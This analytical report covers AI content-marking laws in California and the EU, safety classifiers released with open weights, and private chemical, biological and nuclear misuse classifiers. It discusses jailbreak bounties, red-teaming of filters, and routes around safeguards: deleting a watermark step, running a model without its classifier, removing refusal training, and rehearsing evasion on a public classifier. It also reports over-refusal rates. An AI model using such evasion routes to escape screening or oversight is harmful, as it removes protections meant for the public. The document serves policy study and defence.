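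The duty on hosting platforms has several weaknesses. A platform that has not tested a model may not know that its output is unmarked. If a separate step in the accompanying code adds the mark, the platform can host a compliant version and a user can delete that step after downloading it. The penalties are also less clear than for providers. AB 853 makes any violator liable for $5,000 per violation, but the clause that counts each day as a separate violation covers providers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders, not hosting platforms. A hosting platform could therefore argue that offering an unmarked model for a month is a single violation.

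On the same date, social media platforms, search engines and similar services with more than 2,000,000 monthly users must start detecting standard provenance data in content and showing it to users. They must not knowingly remove it where they can technically avoid doing so. These duties come close to what Knott and colleagues wanted from social media companies, but platforms do not have to look for AI material that carries no such data. The duties should still help people who would never think of visiting a detection website.

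### The EU's rule and its voluntary code

The EU's rule covers text as well as images, audio and video. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, as Knott and colleagues quote it, requires providers to ensure that output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. The duty does not apply to standard editing assistance or to systems that do not substantially alter what the user supplied.

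The words "as far as this is technically feasible" avoid a problem with the 2023 proposal. A provider may still release a text model when nobody can reliably detect heavily edited text, so long as it marks the output as well as current methods allow. Knott and colleagues interpret the reference to the state of the art as including known evasion techniques, so the standard should rise as defences improve. But a provider can use the feasibility wording to excuse a poor detector, and outsiders who cannot test the detector will find that excuse hard to dispute.

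Article 50(2) does not specify who must be able to detect the mark and, unlike California's law, does not require a free public detection tool. A company might argue that its output is "detectable" if approved organisations can test it, although keeping the only detector in-house is hard to reconcile with the requirement that methods be interoperable.

A voluntary code fills in some of this. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June, less than eight weeks before the duties began. Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026. Dino Pedreschi, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, was one of the three chairs of the working group on marking and detection. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a press release from the Office of Senator Josh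 Becker, includes a statement in which the chairs credit California's Act with an "instrumental role" in shaping the rules. The release promotes the Act, so the statement may overstate the Act's influence. The Act took effect on 2 August, a day later than the date in the title.

The Code provides for free detection, with unlimited use for authorities, media and researchers. This leaves room to limit other people's queries, which would be a mild form of tiered access. In California, by contrast, a provider can limit access because of what someone is doing but has little scope to ask who they are. A company that wants one system for both places will need to verify journalists who ask for unlimited use in Europe, while letting Californians check files without giving unnecessary personal details.

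For text, the Code sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. This is sensible because shorter texts carry too little evidence. Forensic detection, which looks for accidental traces of generation instead of a deliberate mark, is optional. Leaving it optional makes the Code easier to comply with, but the required tools can miss content from generators that add no mark.

Watermark detection is to become interoperable by 2 February 2027. How secure it is will depend on how companies do this. If each provider keeps its own key and answers queries from a shared portal, a break-in at the portal need not expose the keys. If providers share their secret keys with one another, a leak at any company can expose every key it holds. With 12 holders, each having an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 11 per cent. Many companies could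 instead use one watermark and one detector. This is simplest for users, but a method of removing the mark would then work on all those companies' output.

### The tools on offer

Google's SynthID Detector is already moving towards being a shared service, since it recognises marks in media from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as well as Google. It opened to everyone in October 2026, two months after California's duty began, although people had been able to check images in Gemini since November 2025. The portal requires a login. It is debatable whether that is "strictly necessary" under California's new privacy rule, especially since a website can accept uploads without an account.

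OpenAI's public tool covers images and audio but not text, which fits California's requirements. The law may not be the reason, since the tool came out before the law took effect and OpenAI restricted its textGrain detector over reliability concerns. But to follow the free-detection part of the EU Code for text, OpenAI would have to give more people access to that detector.

In 2024, Knott and colleagues predicted a "Brussels effect", in which companies that change their generators for the EU would make the same change elsewhere. The early evidence on text is mixed. Anthropic committed to watermarking text from its new Claude models worldwide, but OpenAI made textGrain the default only in the EU. A teacher in California may therefore receive ChatGPT essays without a watermark, and state law gives her no right to a tool to detect one.

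## Safety classifiers released with open weights

A safety classifier is meant to stop harmful output before anyone receives it, whereas disclosure laws help people recognise AI output after someone has made it. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, each deployer (whoever runs the model, usually for other people) decides whether to run a classifier too. Since 2023, Meta, Google and OpenAI have published classifiers that deployers can download. The image generator Stable Diffusion already had a safety filter in 2022, but its developers added it at the last moment.

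### Stable Diffusion's filter

Stability AI announced a controlled release of Stable Diffusion for researchers on 10 August 2022 and a public release 12 days later. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, found that the controlled release had no safety filter until three days before the public one. The researchers who received the model first therefore had very little time to examine the filter. (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* describes the 12 days as ending in a leak, whereas Rando and colleagues cite Stability AI's own announcement.)

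The filter's code was public, but the developers had not documented how it worked or listed the concepts it blocked. A company building a drawing app for children could not easily tell what further protection it needed. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit material. Rando and colleagues considered this a valid aim but not a good enough reason for the secrecy.

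They recommended that developers document safety measures openly, keep a public record of known failures, name a contact for people who find new ones, and release models in stages. The record of failures is the most debatable of these, because a classifier's gaps are hard to close and anyone could read in the record what gets through in the meantime.

Rando and colleagues also thought removing sensitive images from the training data would probably prevent misuse much better than any output filter. This approach suits open weights particularly well, because a user can skip a filter but would have to train the model further to teach it what the data left out.

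### From a written policy to a verdict

Meta published Llama Guard, a classifier for conversations with chatbots, in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe how they made it. They started with a written policy that defined six categories of unsafe content, such as criminal planning and self-harm. They took opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset and had an internal Llama model write both helpful answers and refusals. Meta's red team, whose usual job is to attack the company's models, then labelled all 13,997 prompts and their answers as safe or unsafe and chose a category for the unsafe ones. The researchers used three-quarters of this material to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and the rest to test it.

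Llama Guard takes an input with four parts: an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the policy, the conversation, and the required output format. It returns "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any categories violated. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the chatbot's reply counts as criminal planning.

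The deployer can also get a score. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and Llama Guard's score is the probability that its first word is "unsafe". ShieldGemma, Google's equivalent, answers whether a text violates a policy with "Yes" or "No". Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, calculated its score in their tests as

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

For example, if "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The deployer then chooses a threshold, as with any other screen.

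Because the policy is part of the input, a deployer can edit it. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard for this by sometimes deleting categories from the policy. If they deleted every category that a conversation violated, they relabeled the conversation "safe", so that the classifier would learn to apply only the policy it received. A pharmacy could thus remove the category on controlled substances from its chatbot's policy without retraining the classifier.

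Inan and colleagues tested this on 1,680 texts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. They measured AUPRC, which summarises what share of a classifier's flags are correct as it catches more of the harmful items. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of harmful items in the test. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and 0.872 with a few examples added for each category. OpenAI's moderation classifier scored 0.856.

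OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard relies more heavily on the written policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier infers the policy only from thousands of human-labelled examples, so changing the policy requires retraining. gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and the content to judge, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a verdict. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, read the model's reasoning on the posts it misjudged, and revise the policy the same day.

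OpenAI first developed this approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model for matching the judgments of human experts. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger public model labelled 46.3 per cent of the test items correctly, and Safety Reasoner 52.2 per cent. These figures look low because the test applied several policies to each item, and a model had to get all of them right. For example, if there were ten policies and errors were independent, 46.3 per cent overall would correspond to about 93 per cent for each policy.

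Reasoning through a policy is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In sensitive areas such as biology, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. In some recent launches, safety reasoning still used up to 16 per cent of total computing power. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

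A badly written policy will produce bad verdicts. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* warns that ShieldGemma 2, a later version for images, is highly sensitive to how the user words the policy. To help deployers, OpenAI and ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source safety tools, wrote a *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* that explains how to draft policies. In March 2026 OpenAI also published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

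### The releases up to 2026

Meta released Llama Guard 3 with its Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. The classifier covered eight languages and 14 categories, most of them from a standard list by the industry consortium MLCommons. Meta recommends using the classifier with Llama 3.1 in its documentation, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, and included it by default in its reference code. The Llama 4 models of 2025 had their own classifier, Llama Guard 4, which covers both text and images, according to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*.

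Google published ShieldGemma in July 2024 in three sizes, all built on its open-weight Gemma 2 models. To save effort, Google had a language model write most of the training examples, and three people labelled each example that Google selected. *Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) reports that ShieldGemma 2 came out on 12 March 2025, the same day as Gemma 3.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025, about twelve weeks after the gpt-oss models. The delay mattered less than it would have for a detector, because deployers could already check gpt-oss's answers with Llama Guard. Discord and several safety companies tested gpt-oss-safeguard before its release. This roughly fits Rando and colleagues' advice on staged release, although OpenAI then published the weights to everyone at once.

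NVIDIA has since adopted a similar design. Its 2026 model, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, checks text and images, accepts a custom policy, and can write out its reasoning before the verdict, according to labindex's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*. Deployers can leave the reasoning off when speed matters more.

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model for autonomous tasks that runs on a good home computer without a network connection. It was Meta's first new open-weight model since Llama 4, 16 months earlier, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). In *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta strongly recommends deploying it with "additional guardrails as required or appropriate". The files for home users are two versions of the language model, a component for reading images and another for faster generation. None is a safety classifier, so someone who follows the basic instructions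 will run the model without one.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The classifiers' documentation gives little evidence of how well they recognise requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. The table below shows where each policy covers the subject and what accuracy the developer has reported.

| Classifier | Relevant category | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | "Guns & Illegal Weapons", which includes chemical and biological agents | AUPRC 0.798 for prompts, 0.716 for answers, for the whole category |
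| Llama Guard 3 | "Indiscriminate Weapons", which includes nerve gas and anthrax | No separate figure |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | "Indiscriminate Weapons" | F1 of 0.995 for answers |
| ShieldGemma | "Dangerous Content", which mentions firearms and explosives but not chemical or biological weapons | Measured only for the whole category |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Whatever the deployer's policy specifies | No separate figure |

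Llama Guard's figures for weapons come from a small sample. Only 166 of the 13,997 prompts and 222 of the answers were in the weapons category. The team tested on a quarter of the data, so the test had about 42 weapons prompts and 56 weapons answers, some of them presumably about guns. Llama Guard scored far above the 0.01 to 0.02 expected from guessing, but the data may have included very few questions about pathogens.

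The highest figure, an F1 of 0.995 on weapons answers, comes from a version of Llama Guard 3 that also takes images. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* reproduces this result from Meta's internal test. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught, and is high only when both are, so the classifier must have caught at least 99 per cent of the weapons answers in the test. The figure covers only answers, and across all categories the same classifier missed about 38 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with about 8 per cent of harmful answers. An answer that openly describes making a nerve agent may also be much easier to recognise than a technical question whose purpose is unclear.

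OpenAI added no biological data when it trained gpt-oss-safeguard from the gpt-oss models, so it concluded that its earlier estimates of the worst misuse of gpt-oss also applied to the classifier. Leaving out this data makes the classifier safer to publish, since people can also use it as an ordinary chatbot, but may make it less accurate on biology. The deployer would also have to write a policy that separates dangerous biology questions from normal laboratory work. Few small companies have the expertise to write one, and a detailed enough policy could itself be an information hazard. Some companies keep their specialised classifiers private, as Anthropic does with its Constitutional Classifiers.

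### The developers' reasons for publishing

Many deployers could not build a classifier themselves. A small language school that runs a chatbot can't label 14,000 conversations, and may not want to send its students' conversations to another company for checking. Inan and colleagues wanted people to have a classifier they could use freely, without paying for a service that limits queries. Meta also made smaller versions, including the one-billion-parameter model described in Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*. In Google's tests of individual types of harm, the larger ShieldGemma models scored on average less than 2 per cent better than the smallest, so a deployer with modest computers may lose little accuracy.

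A school that uses a free classifier still has to deal with false alarms. In Meta's test of English answers, Llama Guard 3 caught 93 per cent of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the harmless ones. At those rates, if the school's chatbot gave 10,000 answers a month and 10 were harmful, the classifier would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 400 harmless ones. The real number of false alarms could be lower, since answers to ordinary homework questions may be easier to judge than Meta's test items. The school could also raise the threshold, as Zeng and colleagues suggest for deployers who find ShieldGemma too cautious, but the classifier would then miss more harmful answers.

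The software around a classifier can be another obstacle. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a toolkit that supports several versions of Meta's classifier but deliberately excludes Llama Guard 4, partly because that version needs image-processing software the toolkit lacks. A small company that relies on the toolkit will have to use an older version.

Developers also publish the weights so that others can adapt the classifier. Deployers can do some of this by editing the policy, which a company could allow through a hosted service without publishing the weights. Having the weights helps most with retraining. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on ToxicChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. With a fifth of the training examples, Llama Guard did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model of the same size trained on all of them. A deployer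 with its own labelled conversations could expect a similar reduction in the number of examples it needs.

Outsiders can test a classifier without its weights if they can query it, so outside testing is a weaker reason for publication than it first appears. Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's and Google's classifiers through the query access both companies offered. With the weights, a tester can also repeat a test on exactly the same version years later, use confidential data and work without the operator's permission. Meta invites people to report weaknesses and says it will look to incorporate improvements in future versions.

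These classifiers are much better documented than Stable Diffusion's filter. Meta and Google published their policies, described their training data and warned about limitations such as poor performance outside the languages used in training. Those warnings still fall well short of the regularly updated record of specific failures that Rando and colleagues wanted. OpenAI published for similar reasons to Meta. In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST quotes OpenAI as wanting safety tools to be available for everyone "to study, modify and reuse".

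### When a deployer omits the classifier

A safety classifier is a separate program from the generator. In a typical application, the deployer's code sends the user's prompt to the classifier and passes it to the generator only if the verdict is "safe". The classifier then checks the answer before the user sees it. Anyone who runs an open-weight generator can leave out both checks, and the generator will still work. A person who wants help with a weapon can therefore run the generator without Llama Guard instead of looking for a gap in it.

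Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which puts some protection into the weights. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites evidence that people can remove this protection cheaply. A licence can prohibit misuse, as Llama 3.1's does for weapons development, but Meta cannot see what someone does with the model on a private computer.

One reply is that most deployers are not hostile and will often keep the default settings. Including Llama Guard 3 in the reference code may protect many users whose deployers would not have looked for a classifier. This is also a reason to include a classifier in a home download like Muse Glimmer's, since many users will run only the files in the instructions. The classifier would use some of the computer's memory, but a small version might be enough.

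Developers can also assess a model's danger on the assumption that nobody will run a classifier with it. OpenAI estimated the worst misuse of gpt-oss before publishing it. Meta rated Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower" after testing its scientific knowledge and its ability to solve laboratory problems. On three of the tests, Muse Glimmer scored below Gemma 4 31B, a slightly larger open-weight model from Google. A hostile deployer could therefore already get much of what Muse Glimmer offered elsewhere, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. This argument will get weaker as open-weight models improve, because a developer will eventually have one that adds substantially to what people can already download.

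Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models may move risky use to places with less oversight, such as providers in other countries, and would hurt countries that cannot train large models themselves. He therefore favours several layers of protection, including checks built into computer chips, output filters, institutional rules and legal liability for deployers. An open classifier could be one of the output filters. But his evidence that restrictions move use elsewhere concerns cases such as smuggled chips and employees' use of prohibited AI tools, so it does not show how many people would avoid a classifier if they had to use a hosted model. Chip-level checks could in principle constrain a hostile deployer, but they would need new hardware, and people could keep using their existing computers.

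### Practising on a public classifier

An adversary may be able to rehearse an attack on a company's private classifier by using a public one that resembles it. This matters most for gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI describes as an open-weight version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner. ROOST calls it a moderation model already in use in some of the most important products. OpenAI's account seems more precise, because OpenAI tested the public model and Safety Reasoner as separate systems and reported different scores for them.

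That difference partly answers the objection. An adversary who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard gets neither the weights of Safety Reasoner nor the detailed internal policies that OpenAI applies with it. OpenAI can also change those policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, which makes a policy a little like the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle. The comparison is imperfect because people can guess much of a weapons policy, and a new policy may not correct the model's own mistakes. OpenAI also has smaller classifiers and can close suspicious accounts, and neither protection comes with the public model.

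Nobody has published a measurement of how much practicing on gpt-oss-safeguard would help attackers evade Safety Reasoner. *AuthorMist* found that success in evading some text detectors partly carried over to others, so it would be unwise to assume that the risk is zero. A developer could reduce the risk by publishing a classifier that differs substantially from its private one in training data and design, though deployers might then get a useful tool that isn't the developer's best.

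### Whom an open classifier protects

An open classifier works best when the deployer wants it to work. The language school does not want its chatbot to help a student make a weapon, so it will run the classifier, keep it up to date and perhaps review what it flags. The student cannot turn it off. The classifier protects the school from users' harmful requests and the users from some of the chatbot's bad answers.

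A safety classifier released with open weights gives the public much less protection against a deployer who intends harm. Suppose that 80 per cent of harmful requests go to deployers who run Llama Guard 3, and that it catches 93 per cent of those requests. It would then stop about 74 per cent of all harmful requests. But the remaining requests would not be a random sample. The classifier will probably screen a teenager's dangerous request to a school's chatbot, while a determined poisoner can download a model and run it without the classifier. If such poisoners account for most of the expected harm, the classifier will prevent much less than 74 per cent of it.

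## Chemical and biological misuse classifiers kept private by AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI run classifiers on the models they host to stop people from using those models to make chemical or biological weapons. They keep the classifiers' weights private, but they describe how the classifiers work and pay selected outsiders to attack them. Anthropic has described its system, called Constitutional Classifiers, in more detail than OpenAI has described its own.

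### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wanted to stop universal jailbreaks. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on the great majority of questions in a subject. The team focused on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who cannot check the science would need detailed, reliable answers at nearly all of them.

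The team built the classifiers in four steps.

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. In the version for chemical weapons, scaling up production of a restricted chemical is harmful, and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless.
2. A version of Anthropic's model Claude with no training to refuse wrote questions and answers for every category.
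3. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. The team added ordinary harmless conversations from contractors.
4. They fine-tuned two Claude models on the result, one to judge what the user writes and the other to judge Claude's answer.

Llama Guard receives its policy with each conversation, whereas these classifiers learn the rules mainly from the training examples. To change a rule, Anthropic has to generate new examples and retrain, but it doesn't have to label thousands of conversations by hand. Including rules about harmless content improved robustness by more than 40 per cent, probably because the classifiers learned to distinguish harmful from harmless content more precisely.

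Users see Claude's answer as it appears, so the output classifier cannot wait for the end. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The team trained it to minimise

λL + Σ BCE(y, p_t)

where p_t is the estimate after *t* tokens, and y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows steeply when a confident estimate is wrong, and the sum covers every token. L measures how well the model still predicts the next token, and λ sets how much that counts. By the end of training, p_t is the highest estimate so far, which matches real use because the software never restarts an answer it has stopped.

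Stopping a response partway can still be too late to keep harmful information from the user. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7 per cent, but in 117 cases the user would already have seen harmful information.

### The 2025 tests

The paper's best-known results come from different versions of the system. Anthropic built the first, a prototype, to be as hard to beat as possible, and ran a bounty programme to test it through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Participants had to use a single jailbreak to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic explained the system's architecture to them, so the test did not depend on keeping the design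 secret.

The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this (90 per cent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unscreened model would give, but nine reached that level on more than six questions. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all. The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product.

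The second version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller, cheaper classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the paper, reports that this version reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That increase amounts to about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The paper tested this version only with automated methods. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the first version, which did not have the low refusal rate.

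Refusals also fall unevenly across users. In a sample of user conversations about chemistry, the second version blocked 3.4 per cent that Claude itself had not refused. It flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set, but 26 per cent of those in a much harder set written by experts. A research chemist would therefore be blocked far more often than most people. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that better models will reduce the problem.

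Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much their classifiers reduce the real danger. They assume that making a weapon takes *N* steps, all of which must succeed, and that a novice with answers from an unscreened model has a 95 per cent chance of success at each step, or 0.95^*N* overall. Based on their most successful bounty participant, they assume that a user of the screened model gets a full answer 60 per cent of the time and a half-detailed one the rest of the time. A half-detailed answer gives a 50 per cent chance of success, so the average chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

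For a process with 50 steps, the overall chance of success falls from about 8 per cent to about 2 in a million, but with five steps it falls only from 77 to 27 per cent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the number of steps and on the assumption that they are independent. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real novice could notice a failure and ask again. The model is more useful for explaining why partial protection can be valuable than for measuring how valuable it is.

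### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to bypass a version of the system guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 exchanges.

No participant passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four later did. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000, published their names and described the successful approaches in general terms.

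Anthropic points out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader gave participants immediate feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix a gap. But a serious adversary might spend more than a week, and would have more at stake than a $20,000 prize.

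The demonstration is still the best public evidence about the 2025 system because Anthropic could not choose who took part and reported an unfavourable result. The earlier bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in a similar number of hours, so a clean result from a bounty can establish little. Anthropic still went on to deploy Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with such weapons, according to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Sharma and colleagues had expected their classifiers to be crucial for ASL-3.

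### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the system. A single "exchange classifier" now checks the question and answer together, because the question can change what the answer means. To save computing power, the final design first applies a *linear probe*, which uses learned weights to add up numbers the model has already computed while writing. The probe requires almost no extra computation. It flags about 5.5 per cent of traffic as suspicious, and that traffic goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for that traffic is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's.

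The paper compares four designs. In the table, an attack counts as a serious gap if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unscreened model would give.

| Design | Computing cost relative to older design | Serious gaps found per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
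| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is impressive and matters for safety, because a company is more likely to run a classifier on all its traffic if the classifier uses little compute. The improvement in robustness is less certain. Testers used about 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries on the final design and found one serious vulnerability, which was not universal. At the older design's rate, they would have found three to four on average, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the test questions and rewards changed partway through.

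The paper contrasts the new refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came from something other than the new architecture, perhaps better training data or different thresholds.

Bounty participants found no jailbreak against the third design in the table that drew answers to all eight questions in similar detail to an unscreened model's. But a footnote reports that experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort, so a company that relied on its bounty alone would have overestimated the design's strength. The paper doesn't report a comparable result for the final design.

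### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

The two papers divide the information as follows.

| Part | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | Both generations of classifiers, and the probe |
| Method | The steps of data generation, training formulas and architecture | Some details |
| Rules | The full constitution for chemical weapons | The broader constitution used in the bounty |
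| Training data | How Anthropic generated it, with example categories | The synthetic questions and answers |
| Thresholds | How Anthropic chose them, such as a target refusal rate | The values used in products |
| Test results | Success rates, refusals, costs and hours of testing | Most of the individual conversations |
| Known failures | Their number and general type | The collection of successful prompts |

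In a footnote, Sharma and colleagues say they "omit certain details to preserve system security". If a classifier's weights were published, an adversary could probe it in private. This would be more dangerous for chemical and biological misuse classifiers than for most detectors, because a single gap might help the adversary with many steps of making a weapon.

The weights would also be of limited use to other developers. The probe reads the internal numbers of one Claude model, so it is useless to anyone who cannot run that model. The other classifiers are fine-tuned Claude models, so publishing them would give away much of a commercial product, just as releasing a detector made from Grover would have given away much of a generator. The method would be more useful to another company, which could apply it to its own models.

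Publishing the chemical-weapons rules seems to have carried little risk. They define the forbidden chemicals by the public schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and list broad activities such as acquisition and production. An adversary could have guessed nearly all of this. Detailed rules about biology might be more sensitive, because a list of the techniques that worry experts could point someone towards them.

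### OpenAI's biological safeguards

Cunningham and colleagues compare their design with OpenAI's two-stage check on biology. OpenAI's first stage is a fast classifier that selects content by topic, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter may be simpler to build, but it also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second stage. OpenAI also has people review some suspicious conversations.

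OpenAI has asked outsiders to attack these safeguards since July 2025, when its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a universal jailbreak for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks on its own. The challenge had ten questions on biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the challenge for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get all ten answers and $10,000 to the first team to get them using several prompts.

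The next programme, for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, had five questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) admitted only vetted participants and put all their prompts, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

These terms make sense for repairing flaws, since publishing a working prompt would be dangerous. But if OpenAI announces nothing, the public cannot tell whether any participant succeeded. Under the coordinated disclosure that CERT/CC describes, someone who finds a flaw may eventually publish it if the maker is slow to act. Participants bound by OpenAI's agreement cannot put that pressure on the company. Anthropic's public demonstration was more informative, although Anthropic's account of it also left out the exact prompts.

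### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic developed another private classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The agency first tested Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic did not disclose the findings because of their sensitivity, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

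After a year of such tests, the NNSA had a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, Anthropic based the classifier on this list and validated the classifier with more than 300 synthetic prompts. NNSA staff then checked the classifier's verdicts. This gave Anthropic expert judgement it could not easily have hired, and the agency did not need to see any customer's conversations.

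Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful queries and raised no false alarms. If these figures come from the same test of about 300 prompts, roughly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful and only about 70 were harmless. A classifier with a true false positive rate of 4 per cent would have about a 6 per cent chance of flagging none of 70 harmless prompts. Even a 1 per cent rate would produce 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 harmless questions about reactors or nuclear history. Anthropic had already put the classifier into use and said that early data suggested it worked well on real conversations. That evidence is more relevant than the small test but harder for anyone else to evaluate.

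Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. It hoped that other developers would use the partnership as a blueprint for building similar safeguards with the NNSA. This form of tiered access spreads the method among developers without publishing a nuclear agency's list of warning signs, but a university group that releases an open-weight model may be unable to get access. Willingness to share may also not be enough. The Frontier Model Forum's research on nuclear security found that strict regulation and the sensitivity of nuclear information leave developers uncertain about which safeguards to build.

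### Disclosures in 2026

Companies describe each new model's safeguards in a *system card*, a report they publish with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training. It lists the protections Anthropic therefore applies: real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from the classifiers, a bounty programme, threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic judges the remaining risk of catastrophe to be "low but still not negligible". Anthropic says it later deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections.

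The Opus 5 card has a section on how well the model's cybersecurity safeguards withstand attack, including tests by outsiders. Its chapter on chemical and biological risk is mostly about what the model can do. Anthropic discusses protections more fully in separate Risk Reports, which cover all its models at once. Readers of the card learn which kinds of protection a new model has, but have to look elsewhere for evidence of how well they work. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra also concentrates on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and refuses fewer harmless ones.

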